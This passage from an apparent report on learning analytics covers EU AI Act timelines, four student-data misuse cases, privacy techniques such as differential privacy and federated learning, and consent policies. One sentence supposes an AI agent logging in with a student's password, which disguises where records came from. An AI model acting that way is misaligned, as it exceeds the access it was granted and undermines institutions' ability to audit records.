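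These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national supervision were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the postponement covers education. The amendment did not change the list of high-risk uses in education.

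| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Wider permission to use sensitive data to check for bias | 27 July 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk education systems | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private university that buys a model in 2027 and doesn't change it could therefore use it for years without meeting these duties. This creates an odd incentive not to update models, even though a model that isn't updated will fit new students less and less well.

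The original Act allowed only suppliers of high-risk systems to use special category data to check for bias. The 2026 amendment extends the permission to organisations that use such systems, and to suppliers and users of other AI systems. They may do so only in exceptional cases, when it is strictly necessary and with strict safeguards.

The ban on emotion recognition, already in force, forbids AI systems that infer the emotions of people in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's 2025 guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or the way a person types. A university that collects typing rhythms to detect AI agents could not also use them to judge whether a student is frustrated. But on this reading, the ban does not cover software that looks for despair in the words of a forum post, or a model that infers depression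 from login times. In those cases, the GDPR's rules on health data offer the main protection.

### A survey to find students who should leave

Four real cases show how these rules work, or would have worked. Two of them, Instructure's product plans and the Unizin data pool, involved LMS data. The other two involved the same kind of reuse, but with survey data and Wi-Fi records.

In 2015 Simon Newman, the president of Mount St. Mary's University, a private Catholic university in Maryland, planned to use a survey of new students to help identify some who should leave. The survey included questions about depression and a statement that there were no wrong answers. Newman wanted 20 to 25 students to leave by late September, before the university took the student count used to calculate its retention rate.

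In a hypothetical class of 450 students, 350 return the following year, a retention rate of 78 percent. If 25 of the other 100 leave before the class is counted, the rate rises to 82 percent, even though the same number of students return.

Staff resisted handing over names, the deadline passed, and nobody had to leave under the plan. After the student newspaper reported the plan in January 2016, the university dismissed two staff members, including the newspaper's adviser, and later reinstated them. Newman resigned at the end of February.

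FERPA might not have stopped the plan, because the president is a school official and a university could argue that retention is a legitimate educational interest. A separate US law restricts surveys about mental health, but it does not cover universities. The plan would have failed under the GDPR on several grounds. Answers about depression are health data, and the university hid why it wanted them. Because it had this purpose from the start, the GDPR's compatibility test for new purposes could not have made the plan lawful.

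### Instructure's plans for Canvas data

In March 2019 Dan Goldsmith, then chief executive of Instructure, told investors that the company had the world's most comprehensive database on education and could use it to build predictive models. The project, called DIG, would compare data from many universities, then suggest what a student or teacher should read, watch or practise.

Academics objected, especially after the private equity firm Thoma Bravo agreed in December 2019 to buy Instructure for about $2 billion. Critics feared that the firm was paying partly for student data. The sale closed in March 2020, and no regulator appears to have ruled on the plan.

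Under FERPA, Instructure could use identifiable student records to provide the services universities had hired it for, but not for unrelated products of its own. It had much more freedom with data that no longer identified anyone. Under the GDPR, a supplier that handles data for a university may act only on the university's instructions. If the supplier chooses a new purpose itself, it becomes legally responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis. A model that one university orders for its own students is therefore much easier to defend legally than one that Instructure trains on every customer's data and sells.

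### The Unizin data pool

Unizin, a consortium of US universities, built a shared store of student data. Its leaders wanted to help create "the world's largest learning laboratory". Jones reported in 2019 that Unizin's members were 11 research universities and two state systems, and that the store might cover more than 720,000 students. The store reportedly held all the data from the consortium's Canvas systems, and members could later add other sources, such as admissions records.

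Universities pooled their student data through Unizin, and there are at least two ways to justify this under FERPA. Unizin can act as a school official for each university, or it can conduct studies on the universities' behalf to improve teaching. Neither requires consent from the students, even though they enrolled to take a course and not to take part in research.

In the EU, the universities could rely on the presumption in favour of research to look for general patterns, provided they had suitable safeguards. They would need a separate justification to return a score for a named student. The GDPR also requires organisations to use no more data than they need, so a pool of this size would be harder to justify if less data could answer the same question.

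### Wi-Fi records and protesters in Melbourne

A regulator examined the new purpose in detail in only one of the four cases, the University of Melbourne's. OVIC, the privacy regulator of the Australian state of Victoria, describes in *Investigation into the use of surveillance by the University of Melbourne* (2025) how the university used Wi-Fi records to identify people who had occupied a building in May 2024.

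On 20 May the university ordered the protesters to leave. It then listed the accounts that had connected to Wi-Fi in the building between 20 and 23 May, found the students' card photographs and compared them with security camera footage. This identified 22 students. The university brought misconduct proceedings against 20 of them and upheld at least one allegation against 19, who each received a reprimand and caution. Three members of staff received written warnings.

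Victoria's rules resemble the GDPR's purpose limitation. An organisation may use personal information for the main purpose for which it was collected, or for another purpose if an exception applies. The university argued that investigating misconduct had always been one of its main purposes for collecting the records. The regulator disagreed, because the university continuously recorded the location of every connected user but had never before used the records in this way. The main purpose of the records was to provide and secure the network.

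One exception allows data to be used for a related purpose that people would reasonably expect. OVIC found that locating protesters was too remote from running a network, and that students had good reason not to expect it. In 2016 the university had publicly said that its Wi-Fi analysis could not identify individuals and that it would need their permission to identify them. The policies it later relied on mentioned investigations, but the context suggested that these were investigations into misuse of the network. A fault had also probably prevented new users from seeing the Wi-Fi terms since April 2023.

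Another exception allows a use that is necessary to investigate unlawful activity. The regulator accepted that students might have broken university regulations that have the force of law. The university argued that the use was necessary because the occupation had affected 814 classes and 16,950 students, and because relying on camera footage alone would have been more intrusive and risked mistaken identity. The regulator replied that the records were not necessary just because they were useful or convenient. It also found that the harm to privacy was excessive, since it had to be proportionate to the aim.

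The regulator did not object to the camera footage, because the university had installed cameras partly to detect antisocial behaviour and had told people so. But the university's use of other records in the same investigation was unlawful. A university would face the same difficulty if it wanted to use LMS logs in misconduct cases but had collected them only to run courses.

The regulator classed the breaches as serious but did not issue a formal compliance notice, because the University of Melbourne had cooperated and agreed to changes. The university was writing a surveillance policy, and from March 2025 it asked students to accept new Wi-Fi terms meant to make explicit that it might use location data in misconduct investigations. It conceded that it could have given clearer notice but continued to defend its use of the data.

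Clearer terms would make a similar use of student records easier to defend, because students could no longer say they had not been warned. The university would still have to show that the use was proportionate. None of the regulator's proposed actions would have reversed the 19 reprimands.

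## Technical ways to protect the data

Even when a university may lawfully analyse its activity logs, the analysts rarely need a complete copy with names. Each method in this table reduces what analysts or data thieves could learn about a student.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it protects against | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and keeping less | Every event the LMS could log | Fewer details, kept for less time | Theft or misuse of data that no longer exist | Nobody can go back to check the details |
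| Pseudonymisation | Named records | The same records under codes | Analysts recognising students by name | Outsiders who know a few of a student's events |
| k-anonymity | Individual records | Coarser records that match in groups | Matching on the characteristics the publisher chose | Characteristics the publisher overlooked |
| Differential privacy | Individual records | Statistics or models with random noise | Working out one person's data from a result | Small groups |
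| Synthetic data | Individual records | Artificial records with similar patterns | Release of the real records | Distorted patterns and some leakage |
| Federated learning | Records at several institutions | One shared model | Pooling everyone's records in one place | Leaks through the model |

### Collecting and keeping less

Attackers cannot steal a page view that the university never stored or has already deleted. If 30,000 students each generate 600 page views a week, a 12-week term produces 216 million entries. If the university needs only the number of days each student was active, it can calculate that number every week, keep the resulting 360,000 numbers and delete the page views. It also has to delete the backups and any copies that other companies hold.

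Once a university deletes the full log, nobody can check the numbers calculated from it. A student who disputes them could no longer show that half of her page views came from a tablet in sleep mode, and analysts who found a mistake in their calculation could not redo it. The university could reduce this problem by keeping the full log until students can no longer appeal their results.

### Replacing names with codes

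Pseudonymisation is the most common way to share educational data, as Ito, Hsu and Ogata note in *Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation* (2026). It works well for some purposes. An analyst building a prediction model doesn't need students' names, and replacing them with codes keeps the analyst from accidentally recognising a neighbour's grades.

Some codes used to replace students' names are easy to reverse. If a university makes them by putting eight-digit student numbers through a public scrambling formula, anyone can put all 100 million possible numbers through the same formula and look for matches. Random codes avoid this if the university stores the list linking them to names separately. Even then, the recorded events are unchanged, so anyone who knows a few times when a student was online may still find that student's record.

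### Hiding each student in a group

A dataset is k-anonymous if every record matches at least k − 1 others on characteristics an outsider might know, such as age, gender and country. Publishers often choose a k of 5. To reach that level, they replace specific details with broader ones, such as a country with its continent, and delete values or whole records that still stand out.

Harvard and MIT used k-anonymity to publish the records of 476,532 students who had taken their open online courses on edX. They chose a k of 5 to comply with FERPA. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, showed that many of these students were still identifiable.

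The publishers treated each of the 16 courses separately. Within a course, at least five students had to share the same gender, year of birth, country and number of forum posts. The publishers also checked which combinations of courses students had taken, but they did not check all these details together. When Cohen checked them together, 33,925 students (7.1 percent) were unique. Some of these students may not really have been unique, because many students had not stated their gender or year of birth, but 9,125 would have been unique whatever the missing answers were. The number of forum posts they made in each course was enough to single out 120 students, and at least 23 classmates could have picked out each of them.

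Cohen then searched LinkedIn for 135 students whose course certificates made them distinctive, and identified three with an estimated confidence of 90 to 95 percent. An ethics board had forbidden contacting them to confirm the matches. The published data showed that all three had failed to complete at least one course. The success rate was low, but the search required only a one-month subscription, at about $120.

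Even a group that satisfies k-anonymity can reveal too much. If all five matching students failed, anyone who knows that a student is in the group also knows that she failed. Stricter versions of k-anonymity require the students in a group to have varied results, but Cohen proved that these can also leak. If software hides a value only when the students in a group differ on it, an attacker who sees that the value is hidden can infer that they differ. With enough clues like this, an attacker can sometimes reconstruct much of the hidden data. Cohen's proof uses specially constructed data, so it shows that the method has no general guarantee but does not measure how often it would fail on real datasets.

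K-anonymity works poorly for activity logs because an outsider might know almost any of the times in them and use them to identify a student. To make each student's record identical to at least four others, a university would have to remove most of what makes the logs useful.

### Differential privacy

Statistics can also reveal something about an individual. Suppose a dashboard shows that 6 of the 30 students in a class were inactive last week. One student then leaves the course, and the figure for the same week drops to 5. Anyone who knows who left can tell that the student was inactive.

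Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to results. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of possible results T,

Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T].

Changing one student's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, where ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, a result that had a 10 percent chance of appearing can have at most about an 11 percent chance after the change. If ε is 1, the limit is about 27 percent. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but needs more noise.

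Liu and colleagues repeat the common advice that an ε of up to 1 gives strong protection and that values between 1 and 10 are a reasonable compromise. An ε of 10 is very permissive, since e^10 is about 22,000. A system with that setting may be safe in practice, but the inequality gives little assurance that it is.

To publish the number of inactive students with this guarantee, a university would:

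1. Count the inactive students, here 6.
2. Work out how much one student could change the count. The answer is 1.
3. Draw a random number from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides, with a scale of 1/ε.
4. Add the random number to the count and publish the sum.

The noise satisfies the inequality because the likelihood of publishing a number x when the true count is c is proportional to e^(−ε|x − c|). If c changes by 1, this likelihood changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

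The average size of the error is 1/ε, however many students there are. The table assumes that a fifth of the students are inactive.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1 student | 10 students |
| Class of 30, of whom 6 are inactive | 17 percent of the true count | 167 percent |
| University of 30,000, of whom 6,000 are inactive | 0.02 percent | 0.2 percent |

With an ε of 0.1, the figure for the university is still very accurate, but the figure for the class is useless. Publishing a new count every week makes the problem worse, because under the simplest rule the values of ε add up. To keep the total for a 12-week term at 1, the university would have to use an ε of 1/12 each week, which raises the average error to 12 students.

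Universities can also add noise to a prediction model's training data, during training or to the finished predictions. Liu and colleagues tested all three on a public dataset from the UK's Open University with more than 30,000 rows, using logistic regression to predict whether students would pass a course. They tried seven values of ε, from 0.01 to 10,000. They judged that adding noise to the predictions with an ε of 0.1 best balanced privacy and accuracy, and reported a loss of accuracy close to zero. Noise added during training reduced accuracy the most.

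They also attacked their own models with membership inference, which means trying to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. They scored each attack as its rate of correct detections minus its rate of false alarms, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The highest scores were only about 0.02. This is reassuring about the model, but it is little evidence of whether the noise helped, since the attack barely worked even when ε was 10,000 and there was almost no noise. A simple regression trained on so many students probably retains little about any one of them.

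Liu and colleagues warn that differential privacy is unsuitable for groups of fewer than about 50 and for analyses that must be precise or immediate. Many university courses have fewer students than that, and an early alert should arrive within days.

### Synthetic data

A university can also share synthetic student records. A program learns patterns from the real records, such as how often students in debt drop out, and generates new records with similar patterns. Outside researchers can use these to practise or to test software without seeing a real student's file.

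Zheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Privacy Audit Workflow for Synthetic and Distilled Data in Dropout Support*, tested how well synthetic and distilled data preserve the facts that a university might act on. They produced several artificial versions of data on 4,424 real higher education students. They then trained a dropout model on each version and measured its AUC on real students they had set aside. They also estimated how dropout differed between students with and without a scholarship, paid-up fees or debts, after adjusting for their backgrounds.

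| Training data | AUC | Scholarship | Fees paid up to date | In debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.819 | −19 points | −57 points | +34 points |
| Distilled: 1,000 records optimised for training a model | 0.802 | −21 | −37 | +19 |
| Neural network trained to imitate real records | 0.799 | −9 | −30 | +14 |
| Statistical copy of the columns and their correlations | 0.755 | −6 | −13 | +8 |
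| Generator with differential privacy, ε = 1 | 0.751 | −27 | −68 | +54 |

A dropout model trained on the neural network's data was almost as good as one trained on the real records, but those data roughly halved all three differences. A university that relied on them could greatly underestimate how much help with fees matters. The differentially private data exaggerated every difference. With an ε of 10, the generator reproduced the effect of debt almost exactly but still halved the effect of scholarships. Every version preserved the direction of each difference.

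Artificial records can also stay too close to real ones. Of the artificial versions, the distilled data predicted dropout best but was also closest to the real student records in the training data. Zheng and colleagues do not claim that this closeness would expose anyone, but they advise against releasing such data widely without further controls. They could not inspect how their differentially private generator calculated its noise, so they could not verify its stated ε. They conclude that universities should check findings from generated data against real records before using them to make decisions about students.

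Findings from synthetic data often fail to hold up when the analysis is repeated on the real data. Ito and colleagues made synthetic study logs for a Japanese secondary school with 120 pupils in each of three years. They added noise to a few summary statistics, with an ε of 1, and had language models write programs that generated pupils to match the noisy statistics. Four researchers analysed the synthetic logs and sent 25 requests to repeat an analysis on the real data. In one case most of the findings held up, in 16 some did, and in eight none did. Counting each partial success as half gives a success rate of 36 percent. University modules are often smaller than these year groups, so their synthetic logs may be no more reliable.

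The checks also leaked information. One researcher was looking for causes rather than correlations. The output from this researcher's requests was shorter than other researchers', but revealed much more clearly whether a given pupil was in the data. The method may have been unusually sensitive to pupils who differed from the rest. Limiting the length of the output researchers can take away is therefore not enough to protect privacy.

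*A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction* (Fields, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Concordia University Wisconsin held the records of 720 students. Researchers there and at two other universities received made-up data with the right columns and plausible values, such as grade averages between 0 and 4, but no statistical connection to the real students. They used these data only to write and test their programs. Concordia then reviewed each program, ran it on the real records and returned the results, which therefore did not rely on patterns in the made-up data.

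The method worked, although the models identified only 37 to 42 percent of the students who left. The researchers attribute this to the small number of leavers in the data. Concordia's own model, built in the same way, did no better than the others. The method depends on a staff member who can recognise a program that would covertly extract individual records.

Fields and colleagues found that training on ordinary synthetic data reduced four measures of performance by an average of 34 percent. The dataset they copied was artificial, so the figure may not apply to real students. Adding differential privacy with an ε below 1 made the models unusable, whereas Liu and colleagues lost almost no accuracy at an ε of 0.1. This may be because a synthetic dataset has to reproduce the relationships among all its columns, while Liu and colleagues needed only one model to work.

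### Training a model without pooling the records

In federated learning, several institutions train a model together while each keeps its own records. A central server coordinates the work:

1. The server sends every institution the same starting model.
2. Each institution improves the model using its own students' records.
3. Each institution sends back the model's new weights, but no records.
4. The server averages the weights, counting larger institutions more, and sends out the result for another round.

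If K institutions have n₁ to n_K students and arrive at weights w₁ to w_K, the shared weight is

w = (n₁w₁ + … + n_Kw_K) / (n₁ + … + n_K).

For example, a university with 1,000 students may find a weight of 0.10 for days since last login, and one with 3,000 students a weight of 0.20. The shared weight is then 0.175.

Federated learning usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Tertulino and Almeida (2025), in *Evaluating Federated Learning for At-Risk Student Prediction*, used records of 22,437 Open University students and treated seven course modules as separate institutions. A model trained on all the records together had an AUC of 0.86, while two federated models reached 0.84 and 0.85. The loss could be greater across real universities, which differ more than modules at one university. The study also appears to have counted clicks over the whole module. If so, it does not show how well either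 approach would work early in a course.

The same researchers extended the idea in *Privacy-Preserving Personalization in Education* (Tertulino and Almeida, 2025), using data from ASSISTments, a tutoring system. They simulated an arrangement in which each of 1,159 students keeps their own history and shares only changes to the model. The federated model had an AUC of 0.777, compared with 0.788 for one trained on pooled data. The two models recommended the same next skill for 89 percent of the students. These figures replace those in the paper's first version, which the researchers withdrew because some features had contained part of the answer the model was supposed to predict.

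Federated learning can also limit sabotage. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Data-Driven Education*, Khalil, Shakya and Liu (2025) found that federated models of educational data withstood adversarial attacks better than ordinary ones. But the attacks they tested were meant to corrupt a model, for example by falsifying the results it learns from, which is a different danger from someone reading students' records.

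The weights that institutions send back can still reveal information about their students. Fields and colleagues cite research on model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct characteristics of the people in its training data. Institutions can reduce the risk by encrypting their updates so that the server can read only their total, and by adding noise for differential privacy, though both make the system harder to run.

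Federated learning also does not secure the original logs. One intrusion at a shared LMS supplier could still expose the records of many universities, as the Canvas breach did, even if those universities never pooled their data for prediction.

### Why an alert cannot be anonymous

These methods protect datasets, published statistics and the past students whose records trained a model. They can't give the same protection to a current student who is the subject of an early alert, because the adviser has to know who she is and the score is useful only if it depends on what she did.

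Differential privacy quantifies the conflict between privacy and prediction. Suppose a university applied it to the alerts themselves, and a student who logs in every day had a 10 percent chance of triggering one. If the same student stopped logging in for three weeks, the chance could rise to at most 27 percent with an ε of 1, or 11 percent with an ε of 0.1. An adviser could hardly tell from such an alert whether the student had stopped logging in, because the guarantee is meant to hide that information.

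A university can train a model with differential privacy and then apply it to current students without adding noise. This protects the students in the training data, but not the student being scored, whose own records may not have been in that data. If earlier logs show that students who work at night and submit late are often depressed, the university can infer from a current student's login and submission times that she may be depressed too.

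These methods also do not make predictions more accurate or less intrusive. A student who downloads her readings and studies offline would still look inactive, whether the university trained its model on pooled, federated or synthetic data. If software labels her as possibly depressed, encryption can keep the label from strangers, but the adviser it is meant for will still see it.

The university could give a student more control by sending the trained model to her laptop, calculating the score there and showing it only to her. She could then decide whether to tell anyone, and staff would not receive an unwanted guess about her health. However, the LMS would still hold her log, the score could still be wrong, and an adviser could not contact her unless she asked for help. She might also never see the warning if she had stopped opening her laptop to study.

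## University rules, consent and oversight

An adviser has to know who a flagged student is to help her, so encryption and added noise cannot hide her identity from the adviser. Her protection then depends on rules about who may open her record, what they may use it for and how she can respond. Universities write most of these rules themselves, within the law, and scholars disagree about how far the rules should depend on students' consent.

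### The dispute over consent

Jones argues that students should control information about themselves. The argument starts from legal scholar Alan Westin's 1967 definition of privacy as people's right to decide when, how and to what extent others learn about them. This control supports autonomy, the ability to make decisions by one's own values and reasons. A university makes a student less autonomous when it hides what it collects about her or uses the data to steer her without her knowledge, even if it means well.

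Jones gives the example of Beacon, an advising system whose survey automatically alerted resident assistants in student housing when a student reported trouble making friends. A student might gladly answer that question to help improve the university's services but may not want the resident assistant down the corridor to know the answer.

Jones therefore proposes privacy dashboards, where a university would explain and justify its uses of data and students would set their own preferences. A student might allow lecturers to see her quiz results but keep her library visits out of any prediction. The proposal draws on the Platform for Privacy Preferences, a web standard from 2002 that let a browser compare a website's data practices with the user's wishes. The standard was never widely adopted, and the web's standards body declared it obsolete in 2018. A university could build something similar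 with newer tools, but with ten kinds of data and five purposes, each student would face 50 decisions. Most students would probably keep the default settings.

Cormack doubts that consent works well for learning analytics, the use of student data to understand and improve learning. The field borrowed its ethics from medical research, where a researcher can describe the experiment before anyone volunteers, but analysts looking for unexpected patterns cannot say in advance what they will find. A narrow consent form would stop the university from using a helpful discovery that the form did not cover, while a broad one would not tell students what they were agreeing to. Students who sign at enrolment also have little idea what the university will be able to infer three years later.

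Consent also gives universities little guidance on how to behave. Cormack warns that consent can turn a debate about a new use of data into an argument over what students signed. Universities should not use an inaccurate or discriminatory model on anyone, even students who consented.

Cormack would therefore use safeguards to govern the analysis and require the student's consent for any intervention. After the analysis, the university could offer something specific, such as a meeting about two missing assignments, and the student would understand what she was accepting or refusing.

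A student can refuse a meeting with an adviser, but the adviser has to see the flag saying she may need help before offering one. To give her a choice about being flagged, the university would have to ask before calculating her score, when neither of them knows whether she will need help. It could ask at the start of each term, when it can at least describe that term's alerts accurately.

Both proposals also face the objection that consent is valid only if people can freely refuse it, and students depend on the university for their grades, degrees and perhaps visas. Cormack cites an earlier report, which observed that once analytics is part of a university's operations, students may be able to opt out only by leaving. The GDPR warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, especially if the organisation seeking it is a public authority. An academic interviewed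 for *Learning Analytics and the Empowerment Paradox* (Clark, 2025) similarly thought that students had to sign up to everything or not go to university.

The objection to relying on consent is strongest for data that students cannot avoid producing, and weaker for offers of help that they can refuse without being disadvantaged. Consent therefore makes most sense for optional services, and students need other safeguards for processing they cannot avoid.

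### Who agrees, and how refusals skew the data

Research by Li and colleagues, cited by Clark and by Varadaraju and Vijayakumar, found that some groups of students are more willing to consent than others. Clark adds that refusing may be rational for groups with reasons to distrust surveillance.

Cormack also expects far fewer students to join a system they must opt into than to stay in one they must opt out of, because most people accept the default. Students who have lost interest in their studies are especially unlikely to opt in, although early alerts are mainly for them.

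The table shows an invented university where 200 of 1,000 students are disengaged. Half of the disengaged students fail, compared with 5 percent of the others. Under opt-in, a quarter of the disengaged students and three quarters of the others agree. Under opt-out, 10 percent of the disengaged and 5 percent of the others withdraw.

| | Everyone | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged students in the data | 200 | 50 | 180 |
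| Other students in the data | 800 | 600 | 760 |
| Students in the data who fail | 140 | 55 | 128 |
| Failure rate in the data | 14.0% | 8.5% | 13.6% |

With opt-in data, the university would greatly underestimate the failure rate. A model could still learn that disengaged students often fail, but from 25 cases instead of 100. If only students who opted in received alerts, there would be no alerts for 150 disengaged students, 75 of whom would fail.

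Opt-out produces better data largely because it includes students who do nothing, but doing nothing is poor evidence that they agree. Under the GDPR, silence does not count as consent, so a university that uses opt-out needs another legal basis. Ito and colleagues showed that even a few withdrawals can overturn a finding in a small course.

The university can reduce the harm to students who refuse consent by making sure they can get help without an alert. For example, a tutor can write to everyone with a missing assignment without using a risk score. *Stakeholder Responsibility for Building Trustworthy Learning* (2025) suggests that a clear policy on what a university collects and what it does with the results may encourage more people to share their data.

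### The duties in Jisc's code

Jisc provides digital services to UK universities and colleges. Jisc's *Code of practice for learning analytics*, first published in 2015 and since updated, is voluntary guidance that universities can turn into rules of their own. It asks them to:

- name who is responsible for collecting the data, anonymising them, analysing them, acting on the results and deciding how long to keep them
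- state the purposes, the data needed and what is out of scope
- restrict access to people with a legitimate need
- check for errors, gaps and misleading correlations, and have qualified staff validate the models
- let students see the analytics about them, normally including any labels
- keep data only for a defined period, and destroy or anonymise them if a student asks, apart from specified records such as grades

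Stating the purpose matters because "learning analytics" covers many uses. *Exploring learning analytics practices and their benefits* (Dixon, Howe and Richter, 2025) lists uses ranging from retention to student wellbeing and curriculum development. A policy that permits learning analytics in general could therefore permit flagging possible depression as well as counting missing essays. Jisc narrows this a little by requiring universities to use analytics to support learning and not to grade it.

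On consent, the code largely follows Cormack, who worked at Jisc. A university normally asks for students' consent when it proposes a specific intervention, and it must state and justify any legal or safeguarding reasons for not letting students opt out. Staff access depends on whether they need to see the data. A 2018 post on Jisc's *Learning Analytics* blog had discussed whether students should consent before tutors looked at dashboards, and compared the dashboards to the mark books that teachers have long kept.

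A university may withhold analytics it thinks could harm a student's progress or wellbeing, though it must show her the data if she asks. This exception is understandable, since a student who sees a 90 percent risk of failing may give up. But a student is unlikely to ask about a label she does not know exists, and staff who can see it may treat her differently. It would be safer not to give staff a label that the university is unwilling to explain to the student.

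The right to deletion is unusually broad because it covers data generated by the analytics as well as the original records. A student who struggled in the autumn of her first year could ask the university to erase her old risk score before she applied for a master's degree. Jisc also expects universities to keep auditable records of predictions and interventions, which could conflict with her request. The university could resolve this by keeping the score for its error statistics but removing any link to her.

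### What Jisc's AI guidance adds

In October 2026 Jisc published further guidance on using AI to monitor engagement and identify students who may need support. Downes (2026) quotes two clarifications in *The ethical application of AI in learning analytics*, a short commentary on the guidance.

Organisations "remain responsible for how student data is used" when another company provides the AI, so a university cannot answer a complaint about a risk score by referring the student to the supplier.

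The code also requires qualified staff to understand the models. Jisc now explains that this means being confident in how a model behaves, through validation and monitoring, and does not necessarily require anyone to read its internal workings. This is a realistic standard for a model made of hundreds of decision trees. It also makes testing more important, because a university that cannot follow how a model reaches its predictions has to check the model's errors on its own students.

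Validation may show that 64 percent of flagged students would have failed, but not why the system flagged a particular student or whether the reason applies to her. She still needs an explanation of her own case, which the GDPR sometimes requires. Downes thinks the guidance uses "ethical" more in a legal sense than a moral one, though he finds many of its statements sensible.

### DELICATE and LEAGUE

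Shorter checklists are meant to help a committee decide whether to adopt a system. One is DELICATE, which Hendrik Drachsler and Wolfgang Greller published in 2016. Its eight letters stand for determining why the university wants analytics, explaining its intentions, showing that it may legitimately hold the data, involving everyone affected, obtaining consent, anonymising records, securing them technically and controlling external suppliers.

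LEAGUE, which Varadaraju and Vijayakumar proposed in 2026, has six parts. It is more specific than DELICATE about which documents a committee should expect and who should lead each part of the review.

| Part | Question | Evidence to ask for | Suggested lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Do the law and the contracts allow this use? | Map of data flows, contract clauses, retention schedule | Registrar |
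| Equity | Could the system misread some students? | Results for different groups | Institutional research office |
| Agency | Can students understand and question it? | Plain-language notice, procedure for reviewing cases | Students |
| Governance | Who approves and monitors it? | Committee records, review calendar | Chief information officer |
| Utility | What educational benefit justifies it? | Evaluation of the results | Teaching staff |
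| Ethics by Design | Did anyone address the risks before launch? | Impact assessment, feedback from a pilot | Ethics committee |

The committee then approves, revises, pilots or pauses the system, and reviews it again once it is running. The question about utility is especially useful because the university has to compare alternatives to answer it. In Virginia's community colleges, for instance, activity data improved predictions for returning students so little that a committee might reasonably have chosen grades alone.

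Some of the people suggested as leads are less convincing choices. A chief information officer may have chosen the system and could find it awkward to report that it does not work. Students can lead the review of their own rights only if the committee gives them time, information and a vote.

Varadaraju and Vijayakumar compare five frameworks and rate only LEAGUE as comprehensive, but they scored all five on the categories they had chosen for LEAGUE. Some of the scores seem harsh. They mark DELICATE as not directly addressing educational benefit, although one of its questions is what value the analytics would add. They give Jisc's code the same mark for design, although Jisc asks universities to consult student representatives about design.

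The paper proposing LEAGUE describes it as a conceptual framework that nobody has validated empirically, and demonstrates it only on a hypothetical early alert with four indicators. A university could test the framework fairly easily by giving several committees the same proposal with deliberate flaws, such as an undefined retention period, and comparing how many flaws they found with and without the checklist.

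The Open University (2024) has drafted a framework for checking a system against seven principles, including fairness and security, at five stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished system. Its advantage is that a model that was fair in testing is checked again after launch, when courses and students may have changed.

### One university's code in operation

The University of Surrey's *Code of practice for Student Learning Analytics* for 2025/26 turns general duties into working rules. The pro-vice-chancellor for education is accountable for learning analytics, the director of student life runs it, and a committee on the student experience is responsible for the code.

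Surrey's platform combines activity in the LMS, electronic textbooks and lecture recordings into a daily engagement score. Staff may contact a student whose score is consistently low or falls by two or more levels in a short time. Other triggers include repeatedly missing classes, submitting work late or not using an important resource. The code states that an alert gives staff incomplete information and that a student may have a good reason for the change.

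| Who | What they may see | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Her own score and how it compares with others on her programme | To follow her progress |
| Personal tutors and student success staff | Individual data | To offer support |
| Student records and immigration staff | Individual data | To meet visa, government and professional requirements |
| Appeals, complaints and discipline office | Individual data on request | To gather evidence |
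| Technical staff and contractors | Individual data | To keep the systems working |
| Education managers and outside partners, such as the NHS | Combined figures | To review courses and services |

Several of the rules are stricter than the law requires. Dashboards leave out special category data, and the student success team needs a student's explicit consent to use such data to support them. The university also may not use learning analytics to start an investigation into a member of staff, so lecturers have less reason to fear that a course with few clicks will count against them.

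Students can decline a conversation about their engagement unless the university has legal, regulatory or safeguarding concerns. Staff who do not let a student opt out must record the reason. Students on visas therefore have less freedom to decline, because the university has to monitor their engagement.

The discipline office's access is harder to reconcile with the aim of supporting students. A low score that prompts a tutor to offer help may later become evidence in a misconduct case. Surrey at least tells students this in advance, which the University of Melbourne had not clearly done before it used Wi-Fi records against protesters. Students may also use the data in their own defence. But activity logs can still be unreliable evidence, as the Dartmouth case showed, and students who know about this use may be less open with their tutors.

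Surrey's code does not explain how much each activity contributes to the engagement score. It refers readers to an appendix for the metrics and advice on interpreting them, but that appendix is about recording attendance. Students can correct inaccurate personal data through an online service, but the code describes no way to dispute an engagement score calculated from accurate data. Jisc says that a university should destroy or anonymise the data on request, while Surrey says only that it may do so.

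### Matching the safeguard to the problem

A rule works best when it addresses the reason the data are sensitive. Storage limits reduce the amount of data kept, but they do not help a student whose record contains someone else's mistake.

A university needs a deletion date that someone can check to limit how much data it holds. The Jisc and Surrey codes both require defined retention periods, but neither gives a number of months. A clearer rule would set separate deletion dates for page views, weekly totals and grades. An auditor could check compliance by asking for the oldest page view in the LMS, the analytics platform and the supplier's backups.

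When many people and programs write to student records, each entry needs a label showing who or what created it, when, and in which system. The label should stay with the entry when another system copies it. An adviser could then see that "12 days inactive" came only from the LMS and did not include activity on the publisher's homework site. If a clerk had added an entry to the wrong student's record, staff could find and remove every copy. This safeguard fails when the source is disguised, as when an AI agent uses a student's password.

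A university should conduct a new review when it uses data it already holds to infer something new about students. Surrey tells students and consults a committee before it adds a data source, but this rule would not cover an analyst who used existing login times to look for depression. Surrey's code provides for regular reviews of its data protection assessment, which might catch this, but it would be safer to require a new review whenever a university changes what it predicts, who sees the result or what happens to the student. Lowering the threshold for alerts should also require a review.

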